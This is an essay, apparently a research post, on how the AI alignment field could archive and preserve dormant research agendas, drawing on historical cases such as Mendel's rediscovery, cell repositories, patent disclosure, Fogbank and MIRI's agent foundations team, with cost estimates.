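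After 1900, supporters and critics of Mendel both searched the old breeding literature for cases that didn't fit his theory. In the 1880s H. Crampe had crossed wild grey rats with tame ones of other colours and reported that the young always took after the wild parent. W. F. R. Weldon, the leading critic, cited this in 1902 as evidence that a parent's ancestry affects how strongly it passes on its traits. William Bateson, Mendel's main supporter in Britain, replied that grey was simply dominant. Crampe had recorded his crosses well enough for Bateson to reinterpret them two decades later.

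Johann von Fischer's records were much less useful. He claimed that young rodents always inherited the father's coat colour if their parents belonged to the same species. When a cross contradicted this, he could decide that the parents belonged to different species, and Bateson made fun of him for it.

Mendel's failure with hawkweed shows that a reason for stopping can turn out to be wrong. The botanist Carl Nägeli urged him to study the plant, and he could not repeat his pea results with it. He published the result, lost confidence and gave up most of his botanical research. He did not know that hawkweeds produce seeds asexually, which made them a poor test of his theory. Because he had named the plant, later biologists could work out what had gone wrong. If he had written only that the pattern did not hold in other species, they might have counted the result against the theory.

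For an alignment agenda, a comparable record would list the models the team used, what they assumed those models could do, and the result that made them stop. Barnes and Christiano had already described the failure that the 2025 debate protocol needed to fix, so its designers had something like this record.

How much to trust an old negative result depends on how long it would take to check. Suppose a team would lose three months by retrying an approach that still fails, and two years by ignoring one that now works. Skipping the retry makes sense only if the team is at least 89% sure that the approach still fails. A proof of impossibility might justify that much confidence if its assumptions still hold, but an experiment on a language model from 2019 rarely would.

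Often nobody recorded the failure. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits traced 221 social science experiments that had gone through the same US programme, so they could count the unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. Most of the missing null results were lost before any journal could reject them, because researchers were 60 points more likely to write up strong results. Alignment researchers can post a failure on a forum without a journal's approval, but they still have to write it up.

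With luck, private papers can fill some of the gaps. Someone destroyed Mendel's notebooks after his death. Correns knew that Mendel had worked closely with Nägeli, so he asked Nägeli's family for any letters. *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* reports that ten letters turned up by accident in 1904.

### The case for starting afresh

Knowing an old solution can make a better one harder to see. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several such problems, they had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most still used the long method, although they could have just filled the 23-unit jar and poured off 3 units. People who had not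 practised the long method usually found the short one.

David Jansson and Steven Smith found something similar in engineering design. They asked people to design objects such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a flawed example first. Those who saw the example were more likely to include its features in their own designs, including some that the instructions had ruled out.

These tasks are much shorter than a research project, and people who ignore old work can become just as attached to whatever is popular. Even so, de Vries may have made the same kind of mistake. After reading about a three-to-one ratio, he may have thought 99 and 54 were close enough.

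Bateson did a great deal to spread Mendel's work, but later campaigned against the theory that chromosomes carry the hereditary factors. Moore thinks Bateson's promotion of Mendel held back genetics in Britain. Near the end of his life, Bateson reportedly told his son that his devotion to Mendelism had been a mistake and "a blind alley" for understanding evolution. The later success of genetics suggests that he was too hard on Mendel. His opposition to the chromosome theory may also have had other causes, but it shows that someone can be right to revive an idea and still resist the changes it needs.

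Someone who rederives an idea can also start from current knowledge. Mendel wrote mainly about visible traits, while Correns wrote about units in the cell nucleus that cause those traits, and by 1902 biologists were connecting these units to chromosomes. The 2015 work on the shutdown problem described agents that maximise an explicit numerical goal. A researcher who started from today's language models might never make that assumption, and so would not have to work out later how much of the proposal depended on it.

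Independent agreement is also evidence that an idea is right. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right, and a researcher is three times as likely to arrive at it if it is right as if it is wrong. One derivation then raises the chance to 75%, and three independent derivations raise it to 96%. If the second and third researchers took the idea from the first, the chance stays at 75%. Agreement among three botanists who had read Mendel is therefore weaker evidence for his interpretation than agreement among three who had not, although their plants still provide separate data. Independent agreement is also weaker evidence if the researchers all learned the same mistaken assumption from the same textbook.

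Preservation makes this kind of evidence rarer by circulating old work. A team could recover some of it by asking a few members to attempt the problem before they read the earlier papers. They could then compare their answer with the old one and check it against the recorded failures. Correns claimed to have worked in roughly this order, explaining the three-to-one ratio a few weeks before he read Mendel, but he had probably read the paper in 1896, so his explanation may not have been independent.

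Suppose the extra attempt adds three months to the earlier example with preservation, where the discovery rate is 0.2 and the work takes one year. With a two-year deadline, the chance of having the idea in time falls from 18% to 14%. With a 20-year deadline, it stays at about 98%, so the team can try the problem first with little added risk of missing the deadline.

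## Archives: storing work and making it findable

A team can compare its solution with an older one only if the older one still exists and the team can find it. An archive can help in four ways. It could keep a copy of Amara's paper after her university takes down her web page. It could list the paper under the problem it addresses, so that Tomas could find it without knowing her name or her terms. It could certify the paper, which means having someone check whether the scheme works as described and note any errors. It could also record that she stopped because her grant ran out and the models of 2018 were too weak, since someone who had only the paper might assume that the scheme had failed.

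Keeping a copy of old work costs almost nothing, but finding, checking and explaining it takes time. Most alignment research is already public, so the case for spending more on archives depends mainly on whether those tasks are worth the time.

### Cells in a public collection

The best measurement of what an archive adds comes from biology. A biological resource centre stores cells, microorganisms and DNA, checks that they are labelled correctly, and supplies samples to other scientists. In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2006) studied the largest of these centres, the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia, to find out whether scientists build more on a discovery once the materials behind it are in such a centre.

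A simple comparison of articles with and without deposited materials would be misleading, because the centre tends to acquire materials that are already important. Even before their materials arrived, the articles in the study received almost twice as many citations as others from the same journals and years. Furman and Stern therefore looked for collections that had moved for reasons unrelated to their use, and found three. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs in the early 1980s because of institution-wide funding problems. The third moved after Adi Gazdar, who had maintained it, left the National Cancer Institute for a university in Texas.

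The three collections included materials behind 108 articles. Furman and Stern compared the change in citations to these articles with the change for a control group of similar articles whose materials had not moved, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose citations to the first group rise from 10 a year to 12, while citations to the control group fall from 5 to 4. Citations are now 1.2 times their earlier level in the first group and 0.8 times in the control group, so the estimated effect of the move is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, a gain of 50%.

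The full model does this for every article and year at once. In simplified form, the expected number of citations to article i in year t is

C(i, t) = exp(γ(i) + β(t) + δ(a) + ψ × P(i, t))

Here γ is the article's general popularity, β is the effect of the calendar year, and δ is the effect of the article's age, a. P is 1 once the material is available from the centre and 0 before. The gain from the move is exp(ψ) − 1. Furman and Stern treated the year of each transfer and the years on either side separately, because word of a move spread early and some materials took up to two years to become available.

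Furman and Stern (2011) concluded in the published version of *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* that effective institutions amplify the impact of individual discoveries. According to MIT News' *How research goes viral*, the published comparison used 108 control articles, and citations rose by 57–135% after the research materials moved to biological resource centers.

In the 2006 version, the citation gain grew from about 20% just after the transfer to more than 100% ten years later. This suggests that scientists forgot the deposited work more slowly than they otherwise would have, which is what we would want from an archive of dormant agendas. However, citations also rose slightly two and three years before the transfers, so the transfers may have been partly related to demand. When Furman and Stern allowed the deposited articles to follow their own trend over time, the estimated gain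 fell from 135% to 46%. That is still large, but planners probably shouldn't use the top of the published range.

Articles in lesser-known journals gained 116%, compared with 70% for those in leading ones, according to MIT News. One possible explanation is that a centre's decision to test and stock material certifies the result, and readers learn less from this when they already trust the journal. The difference between journals was only weakly significant, though, and in the 2006 version, articles that had been less cited before the move did not gain significantly more than others. Articles by authors outside the US did gain more, perhaps because American readers found their work harder to judge.

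If certification explains these differences, it could help a neglected alignment proposal by an unknown author more than it would help one by Paul Christiano. But certifying alignment proposals would be harder. A technician can test whether a cell line is labeled correctly, while an expert checking a proposal for supervising advanced AI may have to understand a long argument and still leave its main assumption untested.

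### What a citation costs

Furman and Stern also compared the cost of depositing a material with the cost of funding new research. They assumed that a deposit costs $10,000, the top of the range in a survey, and that new research costs about $2,900 per citation. For the articles in their study, they estimated that a deposit adds about 41 citations in five years, at roughly $240 each. The claim that depositing materials lowers the cost per citation about tenfold comes from this comparison.

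Those articles were already unusually popular. For an ordinary article from a biology department outside the top ten, the same method gives fewer than 10 extra citations at about $1,000 each, only a threefold saving. Furman's *Assessing the Impact of Biological Resource Centers on Life Sciences Research* therefore puts the advantage at three to ten times.

Even the threefold figure overstates the benefit for dormant work, because a percentage gain adds few citations to an article that hardly anyone cites. Doubling one citation a year adds only one more. A citation also doesn't show whether the citing work was useful.

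However, the benefits can be very uneven. In the late 1960s Thomas Brock discovered *Thermus aquaticus*, a microorganism that lives in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Nobody foresaw a practical use for it, but the Virginia centre kept a collection of such organisms. More than 15 years later, Kary Mullis thought of the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA that involves repeated heating. His company needed a material that could survive this heat and found it in the collection. Furman and Stern think that developing a synthetic substitute might have taken years.

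This is close to the best outcome anyone could hope for from an archived alignment agenda. But it is one famous success from a collection of more than 92,000 strains and cell isolates, so we can't infer from it what share were worth keeping. The curators did not have to predict which organism would matter, because they could keep many that never would.

### Why a post isn't like a cell line

A copied text is identical to the original, and thousands of people can read it without using it up. Cells, by contrast, die or become contaminated, and somebody has to grow more before sharing them. A widely used cell line may also turn out to be a different one. From the 1970s, researchers found that cancer cells from Henrietta Lacks had contaminated dozens of other lines.

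Living collections also depend on particular people. A scientist who wants cells from a rival may have to negotiate, and the rival may refuse or ask to be a co-author. A collection can also disappear when the person who looks after it retires. Furman and Stern mention three university collections that needed new homes in January 2002, two of which were defunct by July.

Before the three collections in the study moved, their owners were already actively sharing the materials with colleagues. So the measured gain came from better access and certification, rather than from making secret materials public. Furman and Stern found smaller gains for higher-priced materials, which suggests that even moderate access costs matter. But most alignment papers and posts are already free to read online, so a new archive can't make them much cheaper.

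Some evidence suggests that access matters when texts are expensive. During the Second World War, the US government allowed American publishers to reprint German-owned science books, which made them much cheaper. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser found that later researchers cited these books more, and that scientists at less wealthy institutions especially benefited. Forum posts are already free and widely available, so another copy would add very little unless readers have trouble finding or understanding the original.

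The comparison with cells works much better for private documents. MIRI kept most of its work on the 2017 research directions private by default, partly to avoid helping people build more dangerous AI. OpenAI's Superalignment team presumably left internal notes on ideas that never received computing time. An outsider who wants to revive such work depends on the owner being willing to share it, just as a biologist does with a colleague's cells, and the people who could explain it may have left. An archive could store these documents and make them findable, which the public internet doesn't do.

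### Publishing patents sooner

In 2000, the US patent office adopted a rule to publish applications 18 months after filing, which makes it possible to test the effect of letting people read a document earlier. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) counted how often examiners cited each patent when rejecting a later application's claims as not new or too obvious. If early publication prevents duplication, patents filed after the change should have blocked fewer later claims.

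Lück and colleagues first compared 17,382 patents whose inventors had not sought protection abroad, all filed within a month before or after the change. Among the later patents, blocked claims were about 10–13% lower in the US and 5–10% lower in Europe. Because the window was narrow, a slow change in technology or the economy is unlikely to explain the result.

The inventors might have written their patents differently once they knew the new rule, so Lück and colleagues also compared US and European patents on the same invention. They found a drop of about 7% in blocked European claims. A third comparison used inventions with foreign applications as the control group, because offices abroad would have published those after 18 months anyway. It found a drop of only 3–4.5%, but blocked claims also fell in the control group, so this figure probably underestimates the effect.

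Some inventors had opted out of early publication. Lück and colleagues matched these inventors' patents with similar ones from before the change and found no significant drop in blocked claims. This makes it more likely that early publication caused the drop among other patents. Their estimates of that drop range from 2.9% to 14.3%, which Clancy gives as 5–15%.

This range measures the effect of making patents public sooner. It doesn't capture the full value of being able to read earlier work, because under the old rules patents still became public when the office granted them. It also doesn't show how much repeated research people avoided. Lück and colleagues found no fall in research spending, and they acknowledge that inventors may have done the same research but avoided drafting claims that examiners would reject.

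The 57–135% increase in citations and the 3–14% reduction in overlapping claims aren't directly comparable, because the two studies measure different things. A deposited cell line can lead to many new experiments without preventing anyone from repeating an old one. Lück and colleagues cite other studies in which earlier publication of patents led to more and faster follow-on inventions, and new patent libraries led to more patenting nearby. So access seems to help people who are ready to build on earlier work more than it stops people who haven't looked for that work from repeating it. Tomas would benefit least, because he doesn't know there is anything to look for.

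### What alignment research already has

Much of the field's work is on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical posts that runs on the same software. The Alignment Forum took over the posts from an earlier forum run by MIRI, so they survived when that forum closed.

LessWrong certifies some posts through an annual vote. Users choose the posts that have held up best, and the site features about fifty of them prominently. The vote is a good guide to what the community values, but it is unlikely to surface work the community has overlooked. It takes place roughly a year after a post appears, when many dormant ideas will still look unimportant, and people are unlikely to vote for posts they have forgotten.

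Texts can outlast the project that produced them, as Arbital's did. Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, and it hosted many articles on alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its developers stopped work on it in 2017, but the pages stayed online, and the LessWrong team imported them into its own site in 2025. This made the articles easier to find because alignment researchers already used LessWrong. The import depended on a few people who cared about the material and had the technical skill to move it.

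The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. It left a small website and a final report by Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, about its history and work. Readers who want pages from its old site may need the Internet Archive's copies. The institute's papers are mostly in journals and other repositories, so the field probably lost little published text when it closed. Its researchers' conversations and unfinished ideas were more likely to be lost, and a website would not have preserved them.

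LessWrong and the Alignment Forum depend on one nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, and therefore on its donors. If Lightcone failed, other people would still have copies of many posts. The Alignment Research Dataset, which Jan Kirchner and colleagues released in 2022, collects forum posts, papers, blogs and interview transcripts. They also trained a classifier that could find relevant papers missing from it. A dataset like this protects the texts and makes machine search easier, but it can't include researchers' unwritten reasons for stopping work on an agenda.

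The yearly shallow reviews come closest to a catalogue. When the series began in 2023, its compilers complained that existing maps of the field were mostly too old, and that there was no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". They wanted to help people who had heard about an exciting idea at a conference and wondered what became of it. One compiler noted that the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

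The reviews only partly solve this problem. They give active agendas a summary and a list of recent outputs, while dormant work gets little more than a name in the Graveyard. Researchers can use the comments to correct entries on their active work, as one did in 2023 when the review credited him with $68,000 in funding although he had received no grant. If everyone who worked on an agenda has left, there might be nobody to correct errors in its entry.

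Corrigibility research is a good example of work that people can find but not easily use. The 2023 review linked to a discussion of corrigibility and called the comments extremely good, but added that none of the commenters were working on the subject. It also linked to a "neglected result" by Holtman. A reader thought the result sounded exciting but could not find a short account of its formal setting, why it met its stated requirements, and what it meant for the wider problem. The reader asked whether anyone had a technical summary of the 35-page paper.

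The archive had stored the paper, and the review had helped a reader find it. The reader perhaps still needed a page of explanation from someone who understood the paper. For many old alignment papers, writing that page would probably do more good than adding the file to another collection.

### What further archiving would cost

Storage is a tiny part of the cost of preserving an agenda. A hundred thousand posts of 20 kilobytes each would take 2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Somebody still has to check that the copies can be opened, and move them when a website closes, but one person can do this for many agendas.

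A useful catalogue takes more work. The 2025 review took about two hours for each of roughly 70 agendas, or 140 hours in total. For a dormant agenda, someone would also need to contact its former researchers, ask why they stopped, and record what would make the work useful again. The times per agenda in the table are rough guesses, except the two hours for a catalogue entry, which comes from the review.

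| Job | What alignment research has | What is mostly missing | Time for one agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a text | Public forums, paper repositories, the Alignment Research Dataset | Private notes and unpublished results | 1–2 hours |
| Making it findable | Forum search and tags, yearly reviews | Entries for dormant work, with its old and new names | 2 hours |
| Recording why work stopped | A few public statements | Accounts from former researchers of what they tried | 2 days |
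| Certifying it | Comments, votes, occasional critiques | Checks by experts, with known errors marked | Weeks or months |

The first three jobs would take about 20 hours per agenda. Certification takes so much more effort that it makes sense to wait until someone has a reason to use the work. Until then, a link to known criticisms would be enough. A reader of an early version of the prover-estimator debate paper, for example, mainly needs to know that a later version corrected its definition of a stable argument.

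We can estimate the benefit using the earlier example, with a five-year deadline, a 10% yearly chance of someone taking up the idea, and two years of work. Suppose that a catalogue entry and a record raise the yearly chance by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. This increase is a guess, chosen to be about as modest as the effect of publishing patents sooner. The chance of having the idea in time then rises from 26% to 28%. If the record also saves the new team three months of repeating old mistakes, the chance rises to 30%.

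These gains are small, but the records take little work. Recording 20 agendas would take about 400 hours, or a quarter of a person-year. If one of them turns out to matter, and its record raises the chance of having the idea in time by 2 percentage points, funding all 20 records is worthwhile as long as having the idea in time is worth more than about 11 person-years of research. The threshold for paying someone half-time to preserve each agenda was 170 person-years, although that would also produce a much larger gain.

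The difference between basic records and half-time salaries matters most when few agendas will ever be useful. If only one in 500 matters, basic records for all of them would take about six person-years, and the one useful idea would have to be worth about 270 person-years of research to justify that effort. With half-time salaries, it would have to be worth more than 4,000. Basic records are the better choice for a long list of doubtful agendas, provided that they make any real difference to whether people notice the ideas.

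Before paying for hundreds of entries, a funder could test whether cataloguing dormant agendas leads researchers to use them. It could list dormant agendas, create catalogue entries and records for a random half, and compare how often researchers read, cite or resume the agendas in each half. Citations alone would be a poor measure, since a catalogue could lead people to add references without using the work. The funder should also ask researchers starting new projects whether anything in the catalogue changed what they did.

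Researchers could do some of the archiving when their work ends. According to MIT News, the main US science funders already require grant applicants to plan how they will make data more accessible. A funder of alignment research could also ask for a page on what the team tried, what failed, and which new result or capability would justify another attempt. A team member could probably write it in half a day. Five years later, someone else might need a week to track the team down, and its members might no longer remember what they tried.

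Researchers have little incentive to do this, especially if they are leaving the field. The benefit goes to people they may never meet, and the page may expose their mistakes. Furman and Stern make the same point about biology, where all scientists benefit from reliable materials but few gain personally from checking them. A funder can partly solve this by paying for the final half-day and not penalising grantees who report failure.

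Private work is harder to archive because its owners may have good reasons for secrecy. They could still deposit a sealed copy with a trusted organisation and agree on when to open it, such as after a fixed number of years or when the owner closes. Structural biologists already do something similar when they deposit protein models that stay confidential until publication. Even a sealed deposit would be a big improvement for an agenda that exists only on a company's internal servers, because the company could otherwise delete it without anyone outside knowing it had existed.

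## Paying researchers to keep an agenda alive

Even a complete archive leaves out *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that practitioners have but their written work does not convey. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". If researchers simply never got round to writing something down, a funder can fix that with a few days' pay, but if they can't write it down, somebody has to keep employing people who know it.

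Suppose Amara had stayed in research instead of going into insurance. She might remember which ways of splitting up a question never worked, and which she abandoned only because the models were too weak. If Tomas showed her a failed first experiment, she could probably tell whether the scheme or his setup was at fault. She could also train a student, and she would probably notice when a model came out that could handle the smaller questions. Even if her paper described what would make the scheme practical, someone who knew the paper would still have to watch for it.

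### Losing people and losing money

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing facilities affected German university departments. The Nazi government dismissed scientists for being Jewish or politically unwelcome, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Neither loss depended much on how good a department's research was, which made the two suitable for comparison. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by 0.05, and the department recovered.

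The dismissal of star scientists did far more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their role in attracting other successful scientists. If he is right, departments stayed weak largely because good people stopped joining them, not necessarily because know-how had disappeared. Someone paid to maintain an unfashionable agenda might know it thoroughly and still attract nobody. Waldinger also measured the effect on departments, not on ideas. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so science as a whole lost less than German universities did.

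Cuts in US military research funding are a closer parallel to an agenda losing its grants. The Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research from 1945 to 1970. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, report that political pressure had reduced this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and that it never fully recovered. The number of university scientists, the number of new PhDs and research output all fell. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry.

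In the defence technologies most exposed to the cuts, patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined for a long time. Perhaps companies gained from hiring the scientists who left, until there were too few new PhDs to follow them. Similarly, if researchers from a closed alignment team join an AI company's safety staff, their skills may be more useful than ever for a few years, while nobody trains their successors. But military money had paid for equipment and projects as well as people, so we can't tell from these cuts how much keeping a small staff would have preserved.

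### Could the bomb be forgotten?

Nuclear weapons design is a good test of how much documents can convey, because governments had strong reasons to keep good ones. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the work depends so much on tacit knowledge that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented". If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who resumed later would have to partly reinvent the weapons.

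In the late 1980s, American nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and results from decades of tests, but they still relied heavily on judgement, for example about which parts of a program to trust or whether a scratch on a component mattered. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee thought the country had about 50 good designers, and another thought it had about 70.

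People who know only the idea also tend to underestimate the remaining work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, called for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb from documents alone. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, supplied a detailed diagram and description of it, but nobody who had worked on the American project joined the Soviet one. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet project, said that his team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. But the country also had to build an atomic industry in those four years, so we can't attribute the whole delay to missing know-how. The documents did help by giving the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer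 approaches at once.

Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the bomb could be uninvented. Most countries that built nuclear weapons did so without extensive personal contact with an earlier successful programme, and their first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie also acknowledges that some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. If only experienced designers can be trusted with the weapons, there is a good argument for continuing to employ them. Alignment researchers who apply for funding to maintain their own agendas would have the same incentive to exaggerate what only they know.

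Written records were therefore probably enough to build a simple bomb, if a government could spend heavily and wait several years. They were less adequate for compact modern weapons, in which small errors can cause failure. Alignment research doesn't involve physical work like shaping plutonium, so a newcomer should be able to learn more of it from texts. But it does require judging which simplifications are safe, which may take a newcomer years to learn from papers.

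### The recipe for Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, decided to resume production after a break of several years. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the 1980s production process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The old factory was gone, and only a small pilot plant remained. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the cost.

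In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied having forgotten the recipe but agreed that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

Bad management probably caused much of the delay. The agency had planned two years for relearning the process, but the new factory opened a year late, leaving only one year. It also paused work at the pilot plant to fund other programmes, and put off developing an easier substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that the programme was badly mismanaged, not that expertise had been lost.

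There was also a technical problem that good management might not have prevented. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, but the new material was not right. Los Alamos explained that the old process had depended on a chemical in the raw material, which modern cleaning removed. Nobody had known about this dependence, so neither fuller records nor a retired expert would have revealed it. A production line that had never closed might have, because the product would have changed soon after the cleaning did.

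Paying researchers to remember an agenda can preserve only what they knew about it. An alignment method that worked on a 2019 language model might have depended on a detail of the model's training that nobody noticed. The method's inventors could describe everything they did and still be unable to say why it fails on a newer model.

The Fogbank episode also shows what it can cost to keep skilled people ready. In 2008, the Pantex plant in Texas could not start assembling warheads as planned. It spent $24 million of the $69 million to stay on stand-by, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. A warhead plant is far more expensive to run than a research group, but paying researchers to keep an agenda alive would also serve to maintain their skills.

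Detailed records have worked better elsewhere. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses documents from Rocky Flats, a closed plant whose staff made thousands of plutonium cores and recorded every process. But their readers already work on nuclear weapons, and a newcomer might get much less from them.

### Neural networks out of fashion

In the 1990s and early 2000s, most machine learning researchers lost interest in neural networks, the method behind today's AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on them, told the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) that he had moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute offered him a fellowship. In 2004, he and several collaborators persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation (CIFAR, 2024). One of them, Yoshua Bengio, later called this "the worst possible time" to ask.

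According to Toronto Life, Hinton's laboratory had about ten students in the early 2000s, when jobs and funding were scarce. One was Ilya Sutskever, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky used a neural network to win a major image recognition contest by such a wide margin that much of the field soon adopted their approach.

Much of what they needed had been in print for years. In 1986, Hinton and two colleagues had popularised backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, which others had derived earlier. Yann LeCun had described a similar type of network for recognising images by the end of the 1980s. The main changes by 2012 were in the hardware and the number of labelled pictures for training.

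Neural networks were hard to train, though, and researchers learned many of the necessary techniques from each other. In 1998 the book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* collected these techniques, many of which, its editors complained, had been hidden in people's heads. Unlike the weapons designer, these researchers wrote down much of their craft.

Neural networks would therefore probably have returned eventually from written records alone. The researchers may mainly have sped up that return, because they were already experimenting when the hardware and data became good enough. A Swiss group also won image recognition contests with neural networks in 2011, so the revival did not depend on Toronto alone. But that group had also worked on neural networks through the lean years, so its success isn't evidence of how long newcomers would have taken.

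CIFAR's funding also brought together people from different universities, and LeCun credits it with helping to form a community around the subject. That community may have mattered as much as the salaries, since a lone researcher has no colleagues to check ideas with or to take over the work.

The story is famous because neural networks succeeded. Other unfashionable methods also had loyal researchers, and few people write about the ones that never recovered. A funder in 2004 could not have known whether the method it was supporting would recover. Neural networks were also less dormant than some alignment agendas are, because far more people kept using them than have ever worked on most alignment proposals.

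### When the old guard is in the way

Keeping an agenda's original researchers in charge may put other people off. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the research topics of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published less on these topics, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. Many of these outsiders were new to the topic. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive.

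This is compatible with Waldinger's results. A university department that loses its stars may keep losing recruits to other departments, even while the field gains people who would otherwise have stayed away. The decline among collaborators also fits the idea that people carry something valuable, though the collaborators may just have lost a source of grants and encouragement.

The outsiders in Azoulay's study entered well-funded topics that already interested many scientists. Few people are waiting for the founder of a dormant alignment agenda to leave, so the founder's departure is more likely to end the work. The risk is greater if the agenda becomes popular again, because a funder may have made one person its official authority. Paying someone other than the founder would reduce this risk, as would requiring the recipient to publish the agenda's known weaknesses and help people who want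 to take it in another direction.

Revivals within alignment don't clearly show whether reviving an agenda depends on its original authors. Original authors took part in the later work on debate and assistance games, but not in MONA or the newer work on the shutdown problem.

### What happened to MIRI's agent foundations team

The closure of a small alignment team gives some idea of what researchers do when their salaries stop. Agent foundations had been MIRI's focus since 2013. After its leaders lost most of their hope in the work, MIRI preserved it by continuing to host several lines of research without betting heavily on any of them, because it still thought they were worth funding.

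MIRI announced in June 2024, while turning towards public communication and policy, that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). That August, Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) described the transition. He had been out of a job for just over a month. Discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took up more of it afterwards. He had not yet secured any funding, but was mostly putting that worry aside to get back to research.

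The team's researchers kept working on the subject after their jobs ended, and the agenda was still active in 2025. A copy of MIRI's 2026 staff page on the Longterm Wiki lists Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, under research. If committed researchers would do some of the work without a maintenance grant, the grant adds less than it appears to.

However, Demski lost months of research to the transition. A grant covering the team's salaries for six months after the team closed might have saved some of that time. Bridging grants like this are a cheap way to preserve an agenda, because the recipients already know the work and have not yet scattered. A funder who waits a few years may have to pay someone to learn it again.

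Agent foundations also had an advantage that many agendas lack. In a discussion of the fundraiser described in MIRI (2025), a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. People outside MIRI were therefore already using them. An agenda whose only two researchers leave for other professions would be much more likely to go dormant.

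MIRI's loss of hope may also have done harm that money could not repair. MIRI was the best-known supporter of this kind of work, so newcomers could easily conclude that the approach had failed. Continuing to pay even one researcher gives newcomers some reason to think otherwise, but only if that researcher still believes the work could succeed.

### How few people, and at what price

One person is probably too few to keep an agenda usable for long. Suppose each researcher has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and a newcomer can learn the tacit part of the work only from someone who already knows it. The table shows the chance that nobody who knows the agenda is left after five years. In the last column, anyone who stays trains replacements before the next year begins.

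| Researchers at the start | Nobody trains replacements | Remaining researchers train replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 31% | 11% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Paying two people is much safer than paying one, mainly because if one leaves, the other can train a successor. Assuming that training takes a year is optimistic, since weapons designers needed five years to become useful. If training takes longer, a third person matters more.

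These figures also assume that people leave independently, whereas MIRI's team left together. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the funder stops paying everyone, the risk rises from 11% to 31% for two people who train replacements, and from 2% to 24% for three. Adding staff can't reduce the risk from the funder. Two researchers with different employers and funders would be safer than three on one grant.

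Published grants give only a rough idea of the cost. The two-person project with $60,000 in the 2024 shallow review comes to $30,000 per researcher-year if the money covered a full year for both people, but they may have worked part-time or had other income. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI, 2024), but that covered the entire organisation. The estimates that follow use a more cautious guess of $150,000 a year for a full-time researcher with overheads.

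Two people who each spend a quarter of their time on an agenda would cost $75,000 a year, the same as one person working half-time. Doing this for 20 agendas would cost $1.5 million a year, between a fifth and just over a quarter of MIRI's annual spending in that period. At $30,000 per researcher-year, all 20 would cost $300,000 a year.

The researchers could spend the rest of their time on active research in a related area. They would keep their skills current and be more likely to notice a result that makes the old agenda practical. Nobody has tested whether spending a quarter of their working time on an agenda is enough to maintain good judgement about it. The answer probably depends on how much of the work is mathematics and how much is experiment.

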